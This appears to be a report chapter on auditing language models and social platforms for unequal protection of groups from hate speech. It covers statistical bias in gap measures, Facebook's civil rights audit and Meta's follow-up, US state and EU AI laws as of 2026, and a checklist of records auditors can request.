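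Chance can look like unfairness in all three summaries. Suppose a model refuses exactly 87% of attacks on each of 16 groups, and the auditor sends 100 separate prompts per group. The largest gap between groups will average about 12 points, and the worst group's measured refusal rate will average about 81%. With 683 prompts per group, the largest gap will still average about 4.5 points. The gap also tends to grow with the number of groups, so an audit of 40 nationalities will tend to find a larger gap than an audit of five religions even if the model is equally fair to both.

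Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that common measures of differences between groups all have this upward bias. They recommend the variance, the square of the standard deviation, because it is easy to correct. The auditor subtracts the average squared standard error of the groups' rates. If the 16 rates have a standard deviation of 4 points, their variance is 16. With 100 prompts per group, chance contributes about 11.3 of that, or about 70%. Subtracting it leaves 4.7, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.2 points.

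The confidence interval needs its own correction because auditors often estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling their results, which adds a second layer of noise. In a simulation with 100 groups that a model treated identically, Lum and colleagues found that 95% intervals contained the true variance of zero 99.7% of the time with this second correction and never without it. On real census data, a model that predicted income seemed to identify high earners better in some racial and age groups than in others, but after both corrections, the researchers could no longer rule out that it treated the groups equally.

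The auditor identifies the worst group by its low score, and some of that score is probably bad luck, so the auditor should test the group again with new templates and report the second result. The auditor should also show every group's rate, interval and number of prompts beside the summary, so that readers can see which groups the audit hardly tested.

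## Checking what the company measures, publishes and repairs

In July 2020, civil rights auditors hired by Facebook reported that the company did not record which groups its users attacked with hate speech. By then, Facebook's own researchers had been producing figures on this for months.

### The figures the auditors never saw

The audit began in May 2018, after civil rights organisations and members of Congress pressed for it. Laura Murphy, a civil rights advocate, led it with Megan Cacace of the law firm Relman Colfax. They consulted more than 100 organisations but examined only the main Facebook app in the United States. Facebook did not initially commit to publishing anything, and agreed to do so only under pressure from advocates.

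*Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* (Murphy and Cacace, 2020) explains that reviewers who removed a hateful post did not record which group it attacked, and users who reported one could not specify it. Facebook therefore could not tell how much hate each group faced, which common attacks its reviewers kept missing, or whether its guidance had a gap that affected a particular religion or race. The auditors saw no privacy obstacle, because the record would describe only the post's target, not the person who wrote or reported it.

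The lack of data also weakened complaints from outside. Rashad Robinson, president of the civil rights group Color of Change, told The Washington Post that Facebook would answer his complaints by asking, "Do you have data to support that?" Only Facebook could have collected that data properly, because nobody else could see everything it removed or left up.

Murphy said Facebook had told her it did not capture data on the groups attacked. When she learned about the "worst of the worst" research, she concluded that "they have collected some data along these lines", though she did not allege bad intent. Facebook said it had approached the audit with "transparency and openness".

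Facebook's answer to Murphy may have been literally true. A company can leave the target out of its routine removal records while a research team labels a sample of posts by hand. An auditor who asks "do you record the target of each removed post?" could get an honest no and never learn of the sample. The auditor would do better to ask both researchers and the staff assigned to help with the audit whether anyone at the company has ever estimated the figure, by any method. Facebook's researchers had their findings ready seven months before the auditors published their final report.

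Counting removals by group would not have been enough to show how well Facebook protected each group. Facebook removed about 4.7 million pieces of content connected to organised hate in the first quarter of 2020, over 3 million more than in the previous quarter. Murphy and Cacace found the number impressive but could not interpret it, because they did not know how much Facebook had missed or whether hate was increasing. A rise in removals of anti-Muslim posts could likewise mean that Facebook was catching a larger share of them or that people were posting more.

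### Meta's decision in 2025

Two years after the civil rights audit, BSR found that Meta still did not record the target of hateful posts, only their severity tier, so the company could not tell whether antisemitic posts had increased during the fighting of May 2021. Organisations that monitor antisemitism had collected posts that clearly broke Meta's rules and stayed up, but BSR could not verify their data. It recommended that Meta track how common attacks on each protected characteristic were, perhaps by letting users tag the hate speech they reported.

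Meta agreed to study whether this was feasible, but announced in December 2025 that it would take no further action. It cited limited resources and capacity, and said that updating its policies as a whole took precedence over "granular assessments for specific protected characteristics". It also promised to keep consulting experts and groups that represent the people affected.

Measuring attacks on a small group could be expensive. Facebook's spokesman said in 2021 that hate speech made up 0.03% of content on the platform. If 2% of that hate speech attacked one small group, a random sample would need about 17 million posts to find 100 attacks on the group. Software could make the sample much smaller by picking out likely posts, but it would miss attacks it could not recognise. User tags would be cheaper, but they would cover only what people report. They could also be misused, since anti-racism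 activists told Murphy and Cacace that opponents organised mass reports against them.

Meta could still have run a smaller check by having three people label the target of each post in a random sample of 1,000 removed posts. At the 20 cents per label that Akinode and colleagues paid, this would have cost $600. It would have shown whether mild insults against white people and men again made up most of what the company removed, though not how much hate remained on the platform.

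A language model developer has a much weaker excuse, because it can write as many test requests about a small group as it needs instead of searching for attacks.

Meta counts 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as implemented and one, on publishing figures about government requests, as in progress. It has closed the other four without further action. The completed items include the system for routing Arabic dialects and a faster way for partner organisations to report urgent problems.

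The total of 16 includes four recommendations that Meta had carried out by September 2022 and previously counted under "no further action". Meta's definition of "complete" also covers partial implementation. For example, BSR recommended more staff and resources for the special channels that partners use in a crisis, and Meta agreed to do part of this. Meta improved the reporting tools and clarified what the channels are for, and it now lists the item as complete without mentioning additional staff. An auditor should therefore compare each repair with the original recommendation instead of relying on the company's total.

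BSR depended on information that Meta supplied, and it warned that its findings "should not be considered an audit". An audit should give the auditor the right to draw samples from the company's records, since a company that chooses the sample can influence the result.

### Returning after the repair

Murphy and Cacace published three reports in two years, which let them check whether Facebook had kept its earlier promises. Facebook had replaced a vague exception for humour with a narrower one for satire. It had also extended its protection of national origin to people from whole regions, such as Central America. But it still banned white nationalism only in posts that used that phrase, although the auditors had asked for a broader rule.

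Some improvements did not last. In October 2018 Facebook introduced a tool for hiding or deleting many comments at once, which could have helped people facing mass harassment. Facebook later withdrew it because users disliked how it worked. An auditor who checked only in 2018 would have recorded the tool as a success.

The auditors also could not verify some repairs. Facebook told them that clearer guidance had led reviewers to remove fewer posts that condemned hate speech, but the auditors' report gives no error rates. They also did not have time to judge whether Facebook's changes on harassment had worked.

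An auditor can recheck a language model more easily, by sending it new requests of the same kind. The results below are invented and assume 700 prompts per cell.

| | First audit | After the repair | Next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on Black people refused | 92% | 93% | 93% |
| Attacks on disabled people refused | 74% | 91% | 80% |
| Harmless requests about disabled people refused | 5% | 16% | 6% |

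The repair nearly closed the gap in protection but tripled over-refusal, so the model had probably learned to refuse requests that mention disability. In the next model, the developer fixed the over-refusal but lost about two-thirds of the added protection, a fall of 11 points. If the developer gives 16 groups equal weight and looks only at the average, this fall lowers the score by 0.7 points.

The auditor should retest soon after a repair and again when the developer releases a new model or changes a filter. The developer should keep the replies from the first audit. If the auditor has to switch to a different judge model, people can regrade a sample of the old replies to check whether the tested model has changed or only the grading.

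### What the law requires in late 2026

Three American states have passed laws aimed at the largest AI developers. California's *SB 53* (2025) is already in force, and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to file disclosure statements from 2027, and to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits from 2028.

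All three laws concentrate on "catastrophic risk", which they define in nearly identical words. A model must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
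- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

If a model wrote propaganda that helped to start a massacre, hundreds of deaths would meet the threshold, but writing propaganda for a human user is not on the list. The frameworks that developers must publish therefore don't have to mention hate speech or over-refusal, and none of the three laws requires results by group. The laws also forbid misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk and the developer's framework for managing it. They would not forbid a false claim that a model protects every group equally, though ordinary consumer law might.

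All three laws require the developer of a new frontier model to publish the languages the model supports. An auditor can compare that list with the number of native speakers who tested the model in each language. The laws do not define "supported", so the auditor should ask how the developer defines it.

The Illinois audit has strong terms. The auditor can see all material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may forbid copying, but it must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Facebook's civil rights auditors, by contrast, started without any promise of publication.

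However, the Illinois auditor checks only whether the developer has met its duties on frameworks and transparency. A developer could pass the audit every year even if its model writes insults about Roma people on request. A Roma person could not sue under the law either, because only each state's attorney general can enforce these three laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

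Other state laws may be more useful for addressing uneven protection. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state AI laws and proposals concern bias, discrimination or consumer deception, which makes New York's focus on catastrophe unusual. An auditor would have to read each law closely, since a law against biased hiring software may not apply to a chatbot that insults people.

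The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess their systemic risks every year, including risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. They must also pay for an independent audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the new Illinois audits with the European ones. The European duties apply to a chatbot only if the European Commission designates it as one of these large services.

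Even for platforms, the Act does not require a general breakdown of hate speech by the group attacked. For *Disparate Content Moderation*, Appelman (2023) interviewed about ten organisations that work with marginalised groups and concluded that the Act does not explicitly recognise that moderation affects people differently. She suggests using the Act's rules on risk assessment and codes of conduct to fill the gap. Her interviewees, who included no one from Muslim, migrant or anti-racist organisations, said that getting a wrong decision reversed often depended on knowing someone at the platform. A formal right to figures broken down by group would help organisations without such contacts.

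The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk more broadly than the American state laws do, and includes effects on fundamental rights. Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. The code requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, so an auditor could argue for including mass-produced hateful propaganda. The Act also requires developers to document how they looked for biases in their training data, but they give this documentation to regulators on request and need not publish it.

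The newest commitments in the United States are voluntary. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a White House accord on internal monitoring, outside reviews and board oversight. The accord does not create legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December to "monitor model safety", according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). That phrase could cover attacks on groups, but much will depend on the control standards due in January.

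| Rule | Covers harm to groups? | Outside audit? | Results by group required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, on designated services | Every year | No |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Possibly, as a risk to fundamental rights | Outside evaluation in some cases | No |
| California SB 53 | No | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Every year from 2028 | No |
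| White House accord | Unclear | Promised, but voluntary | Unclear |

An outsider who wants results by group will usually have to negotiate for them. A large customer, such as a school system or government department, has the best chance, because it can make disclosure a condition of buying the product.

### What developers publish without being asked

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra does not identify which groups the model's hate speech failures involved. Anthropic reports bias tests, but testing whether a model relies on stereotypes when answering questions doesn't measure how often it refuses to write an attack on a particular group.

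Jigsaw, and Google researchers through the DICES dataset, have released more detailed data on filters and raters. Most of the defence rates by group that auditors can use come from academics' tests of older or smaller models.

Developers may have such figures for their newest models and keep them private. Publishing them could show harassers which groups a model protects worst. A developer could reduce this risk by giving the figures to an auditor first, then publishing them without the prompts once the model has been repaired. Developers may also fear criticism, as Facebook's leaders did. Withholding the figures would avoid that criticism, but would leave the affected groups unable to show that they have a problem.

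### Does tracking groups close the gaps?

The fifth prediction was that gaps persist where companies do not break down results by group. This remains untested for language models because developers do not publish enough for outsiders to tell which of them track results for each group.

Facebook investigated why it wrongly removed African American users' posts and then tested changes to its review process. In one six-month trial, reviewers who specialised in a few kinds of violation made fewer wrongful removals. According to Murphy and Cacace, Facebook had not publicly studied anti-Muslim hate in the same way, and civil rights groups were still relying on examples and their own reports.

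This comparison is weak, because Facebook may have studied a problem it already intended to fix. The auditors also don't say whether errors fell for Black users in particular during the trial. In the "worst of the worst" project, Facebook's leaders had figures for each group and still rejected most of the proposed changes. Such figures let a company see whether a gap has closed, but someone with authority still has to decide to close it.

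### Records to request

The auditor should request these records in writing before testing begins. If a record is missing, a named manager should state whether it never existed, no longer exists or is confidential.

| Record | What to check |
|---|---|
| Public and internal rules, with all examples given to raters | Groups left out, unclear combinations and conflicts between versions |
| Instructions and findings from every red-team exercise | Which groups the team had orders to cover, and what it did beyond them |
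| List of safety tests and training examples by group and severity | Groups with few or no severe attacks |
| Native speakers who wrote, rated or tested, by language | Supported languages with nobody checking them |
| Rater data sheet, with individual votes | Missed attacks, and objections that a majority vote erased |
| List of filters, with versions, cut-offs and decision logs | Whether the model or a filter produced each refusal |
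| Refusal rates by group for harmful and harmless requests | Number of prompts, margins of error and the worst-protected group |
| Internal studies, surveys and estimates, including unfinished ones | Figures by group that routine reports leave out |
| User complaints and reports from outside organisations | Repeated complaints about one group, and how long each answer took |
| Proposals to change protection for any group | Who approved or rejected each one, and the reasons they gave |
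| Release decisions | Whether a bad result for one group has ever delayed a model |
| Repair log, with the original recommendations | Partial repairs marked "complete", and results from later models |
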